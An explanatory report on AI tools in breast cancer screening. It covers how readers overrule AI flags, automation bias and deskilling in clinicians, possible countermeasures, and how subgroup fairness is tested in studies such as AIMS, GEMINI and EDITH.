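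A Norwegian study, *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?* (Koch, Larsen and colleagues, 2024), supports this. It reviewed 120 interval cancers to which Transpara, the tool used in MASAI, had given its highest risk score. Four radiologists compared the screening images with the later diagnostic ones, so they knew where each cancer was. The software had marked the right place in 93 cases, or 78%. But only 25 of the 120 cases had both a correct mark and an abnormality that was either obvious or a subtle sign of some significance. In 37 cases the software had marked the right place but the radiologists still judged the screening mammogram negative.

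If the same share applied in London, about 6 of the 28 overruled interval cancers would have been reasonably visible. This estimate is rough because the tool was different and Norway screens every two years. Reviewers who know that cancer was later diagnosed also tend to see more than a reader could have at the time, so the true number may be lower.

The 13 cancers found at the original screen are the strongest candidates for real mistakes, because the service had recalled those women and confirmed the disease. The pairs lost 26 cancers of this kind when both opinions came from people and 24 when one came from AI, so the software was not the main issue. Two panels can reach different decisions on the same mammogram, whether a person or AI flagged it.

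### The part played by earlier mammograms

Readers compare new images with earlier ones to see whether something has changed. A shadow that looks the same as it did three years ago is usually harmless, while a new one is suspicious. Google's tool cannot make this comparison, so it may keep flagging a harmless feature that human readers know has been there for years.

Earlier images were available for 75% of the 93 overruled cancers, compared with about half of all the AI cases that went to arbitration. Where they were available, the pairs reported that comparing the images had changed their decision in about two-thirds of cases, only slightly more than the 60% for AI arbitrations in general. So the pairs had the chance to make the comparison more often in these 93 cases, but it was not unusually persuasive when they did.

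Comparison with earlier images may have given false reassurance about these women. Some cancers change little in three years, so a rule of thumb that works for most shadows will fail for those cancers. The data cannot show how often this happened, because the readers recorded that the earlier images mattered but not what they saw in them.

### Do arbitrators trust a colleague more?

At the end of the London study, 15 of the 21 readers who answered a survey said they "somewhat trusted" the tool, the second-lowest of five options. Twelve thought it was unreliable when there were earlier images to compare, and twelve thought it flagged too many calcifications, small deposits of calcium that are often harmless. They were dissatisfied with the tool's assessment in 87% of the 93 overruled cancers and in 48% of all the AI cases they arbitrated.

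Stronger evidence comes from the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, in which a flag from either radiologist or from the AI tool led to a consensus meeting. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, compared what the meeting did with flags from different readers:

| Who flagged the mammogram | Cases | Recalled | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
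| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25%) |
| Both radiologists, not AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34%) |

The panel at the meeting was three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by one radiologist as a woman flagged only by AI, although the AI flags led to twice as many cancer diagnoses. This may reflect misplaced trust in colleagues. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports another explanation from the researchers, that the signs only the software picks up may be harder for a person to see. A panel that recalls only the most convincing AI flags will also find cancer in a high share of them, so the 22% does not show that the 1,800 flags it rejected were equally promising. The researchers plan to count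 the interval cancers among the women the panel cleared, which would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

The table shows worse results for the opposite kind of disagreement, in which people suspect cancer and the software does not. The panel at the meeting recalled 623 women whom the AI had not flagged, nearly half of all recalls, and 18 of them had cancer. Giving more weight to the absence of an AI flag could have spared many healthy women further tests, but dismissing all 623 would have missed those 18 cancers, about 8% of the total.

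### GEMINI: a second look in live screening

The London pairs knew that their decisions would not affect any woman's care, but the decisions made in Aberdeen did. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) describe GEMINI (Grampian's Evaluation of Mia in an Innovative National breast screening Initiative), which tested Mia, a tool from the British company Kheiron, at NHS Grampian from February to October 2023. After exclusions and a technical fault, the evaluation included 10,889 women.

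Every woman first had ordinary double reading by people who could not see the AI result. If they cleared a woman whom the software had flagged, two or three senior readers reviewed her images with the suspicious areas outlined. They were told to recall women with subtle changes that might indicate cancer, as well as those with clearly suspicious findings.

They reviewed 1,345 such cases, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers. Ordinary reading had found 106, so the extra review added about 10%, or 1 per 1,000 women screened. One in five of the recalled women had cancer, about the same as in the centre's routine screening. Seven cancers were invasive, all grade 2 or 3, and four were in situ, three of them high grade. Overdiagnosis is therefore less of a concern than if most had been slow-growing, though 11 cases are few.

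Four of the 11 women had already had their cases sent to arbitration during ordinary reading, which means that one of the first two readers had wanted to recall them and a third reader had decided against it. The AI flag gave the service a chance to correct that decision.

The reviews were quick. A member of the study team timed them with a stopwatch:

| Length of review | Cases | Women recalled | Cancers |
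|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 seconds | 848 | 7 | 3 |
| 30–60 seconds | 357 | 19 | 4 |
| 1–2 minutes | 114 | 19 | 2 |
| 2–5 minutes | 16 | 5 | 2 |
| Not recorded | 10 | 5 | 0 |

Nine in ten took a minute or less, roughly as long as an ordinary first reading. De Vries and colleagues take this as a sign that the senior readers were willing and able to assess the AI's opinion critically and override it quickly. That is a fair interpretation, but an expert who has grown tired of false alarms could be just as quick as one who recognises a harmless feature at once.

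The reasons they gave for the 1,290 dismissals are more helpful:

- No notable change since the previous mammogram: 53.6%
- Benign features in the marked area: 30.2%
- Calcium in a blood vessel: 7.0%
- A scar or other change from earlier breast surgery: 2.6%
- Nothing visible in the marked area: 2.4%
- An earlier assessment of the same area had found no cancer: 1.6%

"Nothing visible" was rare. In most cases the readers could see what the software had marked and thought they knew what it was.

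Nobody yet knows how many of the women whose AI flags were dismissed had cancer. When de Vries and colleagues published in March 2026, the three-year follow-up for interval cancers was still under way, and the last of the women did not reach the three-year point until October. At the London study's rate of interval and next-round cancers, about 10 of any 1,290 women would be expected to be diagnosed within 39 months, even if the AI flags had no predictive value. Only a number well above that would suggest that the senior readers had dismissed useful warnings.

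#### What was live and what was simulated

The second look was the only part of GEMINI that affected patients. On its own, it increased the number of women recalled by 11% and the reading workload by 6%. GEMINI simulated the other 16 ways of using AI from the readers' recorded opinions and the software's recorded outputs.

The study's headline result combines the live second look with a simulated step in which the software replaces the second reader whenever it and the first reader both clear a woman. Together these would have found the same 10% more cancers, left recalls almost unchanged and cut human readings by up to 31%. The 31% saving applies only if one person does each extra review. The live panels had two or three people, which would reduce the saving to 25% or 19% respectively.

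The simulation also assumes that first readers would work the same way if they knew that no second person would check a woman they and the software had cleared. The savings in staff time are therefore an estimate, while the extra cancers detected are well established for this centre and tool.

### What might reduce the loss

Xi and Golden want research into how to build experts' trust in the software and how to explain its results better. Trust alone would lead to many unnecessary recalls. If the London pairs had accepted every AI flag that they rejected, the service would have recalled 2,400 more women, of whom at most 93 had cancer. That is about 26 recalls per cancer, compared with between 5 and 6 at present. Explanations are useful only if they help arbitrators tell correct flags from incorrect ones.

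Warren and colleagues suggest some modest changes that might do this. The tool could state what kind of abnormality it has marked and how confident it is in each box, neither of which the London readers could see. Services could also tell arbitrators what happened later to the women they cleared, though this would take three years for cancers found at the next screening round. The changes seem most likely to help the 24 women in whom the tool marked only the cancer. In the 36 whose cancer it did not mark, a more persuasive explanation would have drawn attention to the wrong place. Neither the London nor the Aberdeen study tested any of these changes.

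The case for software that compares current images with earlier ones is stronger, because it addresses the most common reason for dismissing flags in Aberdeen. If the tool could recognise that a feature had not changed, it might avoid hundreds of flags that senior readers now reject one at a time, and they might take the remaining ones more seriously. But if lack of change falsely reassured the London pairs, a tool trained to discount unchanged features, as the readers do, could miss the same cancers. Its developers would need to train it on what later happened to the women, not on readers' decisions.

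A simpler step is to raise the operating point so that the software flags fewer doubtful cases. In a simulation based on the live Aberdeen results, a stricter setting would have cut the extra reviews from 1,345 to 896 and the recalls from 55 to 45, but it would have missed one of the 11 cancers.

Very high scores could also have their own rule, as in the EDITH trial, where they always go to arbitration. Fiona Gilbert, who co-leads EDITH, told Imperial College London's O'Hare that the arbitration study would help decide how to handle women whom the software flags but a human reader would clear. Automatic arbitration ensures that somebody considers the flag, but the London pairs considered all 93 of their flags and still rejected them.

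The number of extra reviews and recalls needed to find each cancer depends on where the threshold for a "very high" score is set. In the German study *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, every mammogram with Transpara's top score went to the consensus meeting, whatever the two human readers thought. This found 10 extra cancers among 15,356 women. The meeting's caseload rose from 1,403 to 2,264, and recalls from 689 to 838. Each extra cancer required about 86 more discussions and 15 more recalls, compared with 122 reviews and 5 recalls in Aberdeen. All nine invasive cancers that only the software found were of a type that tends to grow slowly.

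Sending women with very high scores straight to recall, which Warren and colleagues mention as a possibility, would prevent arbitrators from overruling the software in those cases. Koch and colleagues calculate that recalling every woman with Transpara's top score could in theory prevent about 30% of interval cancers, but they doubt that most of those cancers could be found earlier. In the German study, 1,223 women had the top score, far more than the 689 recalled after ordinary double reading. Automatic recall would be feasible only with a much higher threshold, and the cancers scoring above it would mostly be ones that human readers already find.

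Arbitrators can currently either recall a woman at once or return her to routine screening for three years. Warren and colleagues suggest also offering some women an earlier mammogram or a different kind of scan. This suits disputed cases better than forcing a choice between the reader and the software, because a cancer too faint to see today may be visible in a year. In the London study, the pairs overruled an AI flag for about 2,400 women, or 5%. Offering all of them another examination would more than double the number called back, so a service would need a way to choose among them.

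## Do clinicians follow AI advice that is wrong?

Even experienced clinicians sometimes follow wrong AI advice. In an experiment, ten NHS breast screening readers missed many more cancers when the software had failed to mark them, but the software's false alarms did not make the readers recall more healthy women. Estimates from other experiments vary widely. Several countermeasures look promising in small studies, but none has a proven effect in routine practice.

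### Two kinds of error

Automation bias can lead a clinician to act on a false alarm, for example by recalling a healthy woman because the software marked a harmless shadow. It can also lead a clinician to overlook a cancer because the software marked nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that both kinds of error occurred in aviation and other monitoring work with older, non-AI automation.

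A second opinion is most useful when it is independent of the first. Suppose an AI tool misses 10% of cancers and a human reader misses 20%. If their errors are unrelated, the reader will miss a fifth of the cancers that the tool misses, so together they miss only 2%. A reader who always follows the tool misses the same 10%.

| Who checks the images | Cancers missed per 1,000 cancers |
|---|---|
| Reader alone | 200 |
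| AI tool alone | 100 |
| Both, independently | 20 |
| Both, but the reader always follows the tool | 100 |

A reader who always follows the tool finds more cancers than the same reader alone. A study could therefore show a clear benefit from AI even if readers had stopped correcting the tool's errors.

The 2% is a best case. A faint cancer is often hard for both a person and software to see, so their errors overlap. The figure also holds only if the service recalls every woman with cancer whom either flags, but the London arbitrators rejected many of the software's correct flags.

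### The 2023 mammography experiment

The best-known experiment on automation bias in breast imaging is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with advice from what they believed was an AI system but was actually a simulation. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

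| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave a wrong rating more than half the time when the AI's advice was wrong. The inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow advice that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was.

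These figures probably overstate the danger in a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion* points out that they show how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice, not to a working product. The advice was also wrong in 12 of 40 cases, which is a high error rate. The table has no results for radiologists working without advice, so part of each gap between correct and incorrect advice reflects how much the correct advice helped. A wrong BI-RADS category does not always mean a wrong decision, since the two lowest categories both count as benign.

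### NHS readers and a real tool's mistakes

A newer experiment from the University of Nottingham is more relevant to the NHS because it used NHS readers and the real errors of a commercial tool, Lunit. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) recruited ten readers with a median of 14 years' experience, who read 60 women's mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, read them again with the software marking suspicious areas. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers the tool had missed and 14 healthy women it had flagged.

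| Median result | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, of those the tool missed | 71% | 39% |
| Healthy women cleared, of those the tool flagged | 21% | 39% |

Of the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the typical reader found 10 without AI but only five or six with it. At these rates, a reader using the tool in the earlier example, which misses 10% of cancers, would miss about 3% of cancers by working independently of the tool and combining the results, and about 6% by reading with the tool's marks visible. This assumes that the reader accepts all the correct marks.

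Despite the AI's false alarms, the readers cleared more healthy women with it than without it, which is the opposite of what automation bias predicts. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy woman in whom six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without AI, but only two did with it. The software had marked three spots, but their low scores, all 35 or less out of 100, may have reassured the readers.

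Alternatively, the readers may have become less inclined to recall anyone in the second round, which would explain both results. They all did the round without AI first, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of the software from the effect of repeating the test.

The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. For cancers that the tool had missed, the readers' gaze paused 0.44 times a second with AI and 0.47 times without it. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes Taib's explanation that readers searched less hard when the software failed to highlight the right area. That is plausible, but a 6% drop in pauses seems too small on its own to explain the loss of almost half the cancers.

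*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists using AI spent less time on the parts of the breast it had not marked, yet were more accurate overall. Concentrating on the marked areas helps if the software has marked the right place, but otherwise it does harm.

Taib and colleagues suggest tuning tools to miss fewer cancers, since readers can dismiss false alarms. Lowering the operating point would achieve this but also produce more marks. In their study, median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more.

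The size of the effect in real screening is uncertain. Two-thirds of the women in the test had cancer, compared with about 9 in 1,000 in real screening. The readers had little experience of using AI, and the study covered only one product.

### Other recent experiments

In Milan, six breast radiologists each read 200 mammography examinations, half of which showed cancer. They read each examination three times: alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus heatmaps, which colour the parts of the image that most influenced the software. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the researchers secretly shifted 30% of the tool's ratings by one category. When the radiologists saw the advice before making their own decision, they followed it in 36.1% of the altered cases. The rate was 41.7% among the least experienced and 30.0% among the most experienced, but there were only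 two radiologists at each level.

Experiments in other fields have found both large and small effects:

- **Brain scans:** nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. When the software raised a false alarm, the share of readings that inexperienced radiologists rated as normal fell from 19 of 30 to 7 of 30. Very experienced radiologists rated 19 of 30 as normal with or without the software.
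- **X-rays:** in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong feedback reduced accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and 9.6 points among students. Correct feedback raised it by 13.4 points overall.
- **Pathology:** *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) puts the frequency of automation bias at about 7%, counting only errors that people were unlikely to make without the software. Time pressure did not make these errors more common, but it appeared to make them more severe. Overall, people performed better with AI.
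- **Treatment:** Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 US clinicians written cases of patients with severe breathing problems. For conditions that the AI got wrong, the clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time alone and 50% of the time when they saw its prediction.

The percentages measure different things, so they cannot be compared directly. Inexperienced people were generally more easily misled, but experience protected radiologists much better in the aneurysm study than in the mammography experiments.

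### How far the results apply to real clinics

Studies in artificial settings may exaggerate how often clinicians follow wrong AI advice, because a wrong answer harms no patient. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers 13 studies that looked for automation bias, nine of which found it. Several of those nine used paid online workers with no knowledge of the task and no stake in the result. When experts did a task that matched their own work, evidence of the bias was much weaker or absent.

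The bias could also be stronger in real clinics. An NHS reader who reports 5,000 cases a year sees about 45 women with cancer. If the software misses 10% of cancers, the reader will see only four or five of its misses a year, and may never find out about them. After long runs of correct results, readers have little reason to stay suspicious. Paola Clauser, a radiologist in Vienna whose editorial Hall describes, warns that even experienced colleagues who are used to a good tool might not notice if it gets worse after an update.

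Live trials provide better evidence of the overall effect. Radiologists in the MASAI trial could see the tool's score as they read mammograms, and they found more cancers than the control group without a clear increase in interval cancers. Automation bias may have reduced the tool's benefit in that trial but did not eliminate it.

### Do clinicians lose skill after regular AI use?

Regular use of AI might also affect how well clinicians work without it, which they would still have to do if the software failed or could not analyse a patient's images.

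The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The software then switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the doctors worked both with and without it.

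The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the change with those done without AI in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The rate of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 6 per 100 examinations.

There are several reasons to doubt that the doctors had lost skill:

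- **Workload:** Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, noted that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been tired or rushed.
- **Speed:** the doctors had 27 years' experience on average. Osmani questioned whether they could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might only have changed their habits.
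- **Examination time:** Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find.
- **Different patients:** the later patients were slightly younger, which would reduce detection, but more of them were men, which would increase it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, though Zhou thinks other differences probably remained.
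- **Results with AI:** detection was 25.3% in the colonoscopies that used AI, according to Healthcare in Europe (2025). This was also below the rate before its introduction, which suggests that something other than the doctors' unaided skill had changed.

Replying to letters about their study, Budzyń and colleagues said they had designed it to generate hypotheses, not to reach a definite conclusion. In one of those letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offered another interpretation, "skill reallocation", in which doctors may practise a task less once a tool does it reliably and give more attention to other parts of the examination. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong.

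A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after they stopped. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% afterwards. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they used AI. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, but this average was raised because three doctors with low detection rates had done few examinations in the last phase. Almost all of the apparent gain from 31.9% disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between individual doctors.

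The two studies do not necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. The Norwegian result is also imprecise, with a confidence interval that allows for a fall among experienced doctors from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland.

The Polish result suggests a possible bias in the EDITH trial, because staff at its centres will also alternate between days with and without AI. If using AI makes them less thorough on days without it, they will find fewer cancers than usual in the control group, and AI will look better than it is. Budzyń and colleagues raise the same possibility for colonoscopy trials. Comparing each centre's control group results with its results from before the trial would help to check for this.

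### Which countermeasures work?

Clinicians are often advised to read the image before seeing the AI result, and NICE recommends this for fracture software. Filippo Pesapane, who led the Milan study, calls it the easiest protection against being drawn towards someone else's answer in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* His own experiment gives it little support. Radiologists who had already made a correct assessment changed it to match wrong advice in 33.9% of cases, only slightly less than the 36.1% when they saw the advice first. But reading first does leave a record of an independent opinion. That record is most useful if someone else settles any disagreement with the software, because the first reader cannot then give way to it.

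The second-reader pathway in EDITH hides the AI output until arbitration, so the first reader cannot copy it. Jabbour and colleagues tested a related approach, in which the software withheld its wrong predictions and showed a message leaving the decision to the clinician. Clinicians' accuracy partly recovered, but they left more patients who needed treatment untreated than when they worked without AI. This was especially common among clinicians who had not used AI before. Some may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this.

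The experiment also tested the method under easier conditions than real use, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. For screening, the result suggests hiding the AI output for every woman at first, so that clinicians can't infer anything about a particular woman from its absence.

Showing a tool's confidence could help clinicians decide when to doubt it, but only if the figures are accurate. Health Education England, formerly the NHS training body, warned that AI tools are often overconfident. For example, a tool might show 80% certainty for a group of predictions of which only 70% are correct. Clinicians interviewed by Health Education England disagreed about whether a plain yes-or-no answer would make people trust a tool too much or too little. The organisation called for more research on how confidence figures affect decisions, so showing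 them is a reasonable idea, but there isn't good evidence that it reduces automation bias.

Explanations have produced the largest measured improvement. In Milan, adding heatmaps reduced the rate at which radiologists followed wrong advice from 36.1% to 17.8% when they saw the advice first, and from 33.9% to 17.2% when they saw it second. But every radiologist used the heatmaps in the last of three rounds, after reading the same images twice. The researchers had also altered the tool's ratings by hand. If the heatmaps still reflected the tool's original assessment, they might have helped radiologists spot the false ratings, but they could not expose a real error in the same way.

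Heatmaps can also give false reassurance. Health Education England describes a chest X-ray tool that highlighted the same areas in most patients, whether or not they had the disease. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, reports mixed results for heatmaps and better results for methods that make clinicians compare alternatives. One method presented evidence both for and against a diagnosis, and another showed similar past cases. Both improved accuracy, but the studies had only 10 and 16 participants.

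Training people to expect errors has some experimental support. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, warnings reduced the influence of a biased AI system on participants' decisions. They were classifying invented tissue samples for invented diseases, so the result may not apply to experts reading real scans. General experience is not enough, since the NHS readers in Nottingham were already experienced. Van de Sande and colleagues propose regular practice with the AI switched off to preserve unaided skills, but this is untested.

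Because AI errors are rare in daily work, a service could occasionally plant a test case, such as an old mammogram with a known cancer that the software had missed, then tell the reader whether they had found it. This would give readers practice at noticing such errors and show the service how often they do. Clauser instead recommends regularly testing the software on a separate set of local images. This could reveal that the tool has become less accurate, but not whether readers would catch its mistakes. No published trial appears to have tested whether planted cases reduce automation bias.

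## Do the tools work equally well for all patients, and how is that tested?

It is still unclear whether AI tools for breast screening work equally well for all women. The AIMS studies found no clear sign that Google's tool works badly for any group, but most groups had too few cancers to rule out a sizeable difference. Diabetic eye screening has much better data. In a London comparison of eight tools, each detected severe disease about equally well across ethnic groups, but several missed more of the milder disease in Black patients than in White patients. For skin lesions on black or brown skin, the evidence is so limited that NICE wants a clinician to review every case.

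### Four ways a tool can be unequal

A tool may miss more disease in one group than in another, usually because its developers had few training images from that group or from the equipment used to scan it. Warren and colleagues report that only 0.9% of the images used to train Google's mammogram tool came from Siemens machines, which make up 16% of the NHS's mammography machines. Women do not choose which machine is used, so if the tool works less well on Siemens images, women in some places would get less accurate results.

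A tool may also raise more false alarms in one group. In the first phase of AIMS, which tested the software without arbitrators, Kelly and colleagues found that it flagged 10.9% of women X-rayed on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those X-rayed on an older Hologic model. They put this down to distribution shift, a difference between the data a tool was tuned on and the data it receives in use.

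The third problem is a score threshold that suits one group better than another. A tool might be equally good at telling ill from healthy people in two groups but give everyone in one group slightly lower scores. With a single threshold for all, it would miss more disease in that group and raise fewer false alarms. Lowering the threshold for that group can correct this. If the tool misses more disease in a group without raising fewer false alarms, lowering the threshold only reduces missed cases by adding false alarms, and the developer needs to retrain the model.

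Finally, a tool may be unable to read some patients' images. Google's tool rejects mammograms of women with breast implants and any examination without exactly four images, which affects women whose breasts are too large for the standard four. Two people still read these women's mammograms, so the women are no worse off than before, but they miss any benefit from the tool. Warren and colleagues found no significant difference in age, ethnicity or deprivation between women whose images the tool could read and the 8.7% whose images it could not.

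Errors in the recorded diagnoses used to train and test a tool can both cause inequality and hide it. If doctors have missed more cancers in one group than in others, the records wrongly list more of that group as healthy. Software trained on those records learns to clear similar patients, and a test against the same records counts its mistakes as correct. The 39-month follow-up in AIMS gave most missed cancers time to appear, but AIMS left out most women with no later screen, which may have excluded some from poorer backgrounds.

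### How a subgroup analysis works

In AIMS, the subgroup analysis went roughly as follows:

1. The researchers chose the groups, including age, ethnicity, deprivation, breast density, make of machine, and whether the woman was attending for the first time.
2. They assigned each woman to her groups. Ethnicity came from screening records and deprivation from her postcode. Software estimated breast density, meaning how much of the breast is glandular tissue, which looks white on a mammogram and can hide a tumour.
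3. Within each group, they separated the women who had cancer from those who did not.
4. They calculated the tool's sensitivity from the first set and its specificity from the second.
5. They did the same for the human readers of the same mammograms and compared the results.

The comparison in the last step shows whether a group would do better or worse with AI than it does now. Checking whether the tool works as well for that group as for others requires comparing its results between groups, because a tool could outperform human readers in every group and still widen the gap between groups.

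#### Why the numbers run out

Sensitivity depends only on people who have the disease, so a group of several thousand women may contribute only a few dozen useful cases. The 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the sensitivity and n is the number of cancers. At 50% sensitivity, which is close to the AIMS figures, 35 cancers give a margin of about 17 percentage points either way and 300 cancers give about 6. Halving the margin takes four times as many cancers.

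The table applies this to the 45,602 women in the arbitration study. The numbers of women come from Warren and colleagues. The numbers of cancers are estimates that assume the same cancer rate in every group with a recorded ethnicity. They are probably too high for Black and Asian women, because breast cancer is less common among them in the UK.

| Recorded ethnicity | Women | Cancers (estimated) | Margin at 50% sensitivity |
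|---|---|---|---|
| White | 29,043 | 441 | ±5 points |
| Asian | 6,264 | 95 | ±10 points |
| Black | 4,104 | 62 | ±12 points |
| Other | 1,629 | 25 | ±20 points |
| Mixed | 1,106 | 17 | ±24 points |

With these numbers, if the tool's true sensitivity were 10 points lower in Black women than in White women, the study would miss the gap about two times in three. "No notable difference" therefore means only that the researchers saw nothing that stood out. To support a finding of "no difference", they would need a margin of error narrow enough to exclude any gap that matters.

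False alarms are much easier to compare, because nearly all screened women are healthy. Even for the roughly 1,100 healthy women of mixed ethnicity in the first phase of AIMS, the margin of error on specificity was only about 1.4 percentage points. A screening study can therefore provide fairly strong evidence that a tool does not recall too many women from a small group, but little evidence about how many of their cancers it misses.

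Testing many groups can also make a tool look biased by chance. With 29 subgroups and the usual 5% significance threshold, one or two would be expected to show a difference even if none existed. The AIMS researchers did not adjust for this, so an isolated bad result in their subgroups is weak evidence of bias. Isolated good results are also weak evidence that the tool is fair.

### Results from AIMS

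In its first phase, AIMS found no notable differences between the tool and the first human reader by age, deprivation, ethnicity or breast density. The tool's sensitivity was usually higher, especially in women over 65.

Two groups failed the test of non-inferiority on sensitivity, for which the margin was 5 points:

- **Women in the most deprived tenth of neighbourhoods.** The tool's sensitivity was 7 points higher than the reader's, but the confidence interval ran from 10 points lower to 24 points higher. The group failed because the result was imprecise. Kelly and colleagues add that the neighbouring deprivation groups showed no similar pattern.
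- **Women of mixed ethnicity.** The tool's sensitivity was 4.8 points lower, with an interval from 16 points lower to no difference. The group had 21 cancers, so the whole gap amounts to one woman.

Only 2,192 women, about 2% of the total, came from the most deprived tenth of neighbourhoods. This is because of which five services took part, and perhaps also because the study excluded women with no later screen. AIMS therefore provides the least evidence about women for whom poor access to care is already a concern.

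The clearest subgroup difference, which favoured the tool, was among the 16,104 women attending for the first time. The tool flagged 7.1% of them, compared with 11.8% for the first reader, and found at least as many cancers. Human readers flag many first-time attenders because there is no earlier mammogram for comparison, whereas the tool never uses earlier mammograms. Among women who had attended before, the tool flagged more than the readers did. Adopting the tool might therefore shift some false alarms from women in their early fifties to older women, at least before arbitration.

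Kelly and colleagues also checked whether a given score meant the same risk of cancer in each group. The tool somewhat overestimated the risk for Asian women and for women aged 50 to 59. The overestimation was strongest at operating points outside the range used in the study, so it would matter mainly if a service chose one of those points.

#### After arbitration

The second AIMS study, in which human arbitrators settled disagreements, again found no notable differences. But 25 of its 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 cancers. Two groups had lower sensitivity with AI than with two human readers:

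- **Women X-rayed on Siemens machines:** 5.7 points lower, or 2 of 35 cancers.
- **Women with no recorded ethnicity:** 6 points lower, or 5 of 83 cancers.

Warren and colleagues link the Siemens result to the shortage of Siemens images in training. That is plausible, but the first phase has far more data on Siemens machines. One of its five services used only Siemens machines and had 396 cancers, and the tool performed about as well there as elsewhere. The Siemens result is based on 35 cancers and should not outweigh that, although it is a good reason to test each make of machine separately.

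The result for women with no recorded ethnicity is harder to dismiss. They made up 8% of the women but had 11% of the cancers, so they were not a random sample of everyone else. If many of them belonged to one ethnic group, the missing records could hide a real difference for that group.

Missing ethnicity records may be a bigger problem outside London. The first phase included 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity from all five services, and the arbitration study included 1,106 from just the two London services. The other three services therefore seem to have contributed very few, even though they supplied about 70,000 women and one of them is in Leicester, a diverse city. The most likely explanation is that these services often did not record ethnicity. If so, the AIMS results on ethnicity apply mostly to London.

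Kelly and colleagues estimate that a reliable comparison needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group, or 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. That many cancers is about right for a margin of error of 5 percentage points if sensitivity is around 90%, as it is for cancers found at the original screen. The number of examinations looks too low, because at the AIMS rate of 7.6 screen-detected cancers per 1,000 women, finding that many cancers would take 20,000 to 26,000 examinations. Including interval and next-round cancers does not make the task easier, because sensitivity is then nearer 50% and the same margin requires about 380 cancers.

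### MASAI and EDITH

MASAI, the Swedish randomised trial, cannot show whether AI works equally well across ethnic groups because its researchers did not collect data on ethnicity. Its encouraging results on detection and interval cancers are averages for women in south-west Sweden.

EDITH will break down its results by ethnicity and other characteristics. The trial's ISRCTN entry lists centres in east London, Leicester and the Birmingham area, which serve many women from ethnic minorities. Women's reasons for opting out will also matter, because a trial shows less about groups that stay away from it.

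Even with 660,000 women, the trial may be too small to compare the randomised groups within an ethnic minority. A group that makes up 5% of the trial would have about 11,000 women and perhaps 90 screen-detected cancers on each pathway. The margin of error on a difference in detection rates would be about 2.4 per 1,000 women, more than twice the benefit the trial is designed to detect. Results for any one product will be even less precise, because each centre uses only one tool.

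EDITH's later comparison of the competing tools on stored mammograms, which will measure each tool's accuracy by subgroup, should be more informative about fairness. If the researchers used every woman's images, the same 5% group would supply about 260 screen-detected cancers for each tool, and a sensitivity of 90% would have a margin of error under 4 percentage points. This would show whether a tool misses cancers in a particular group, but not whether human readers and arbitrators would catch those misses.

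### Diabetic eye screening: eight tools compared

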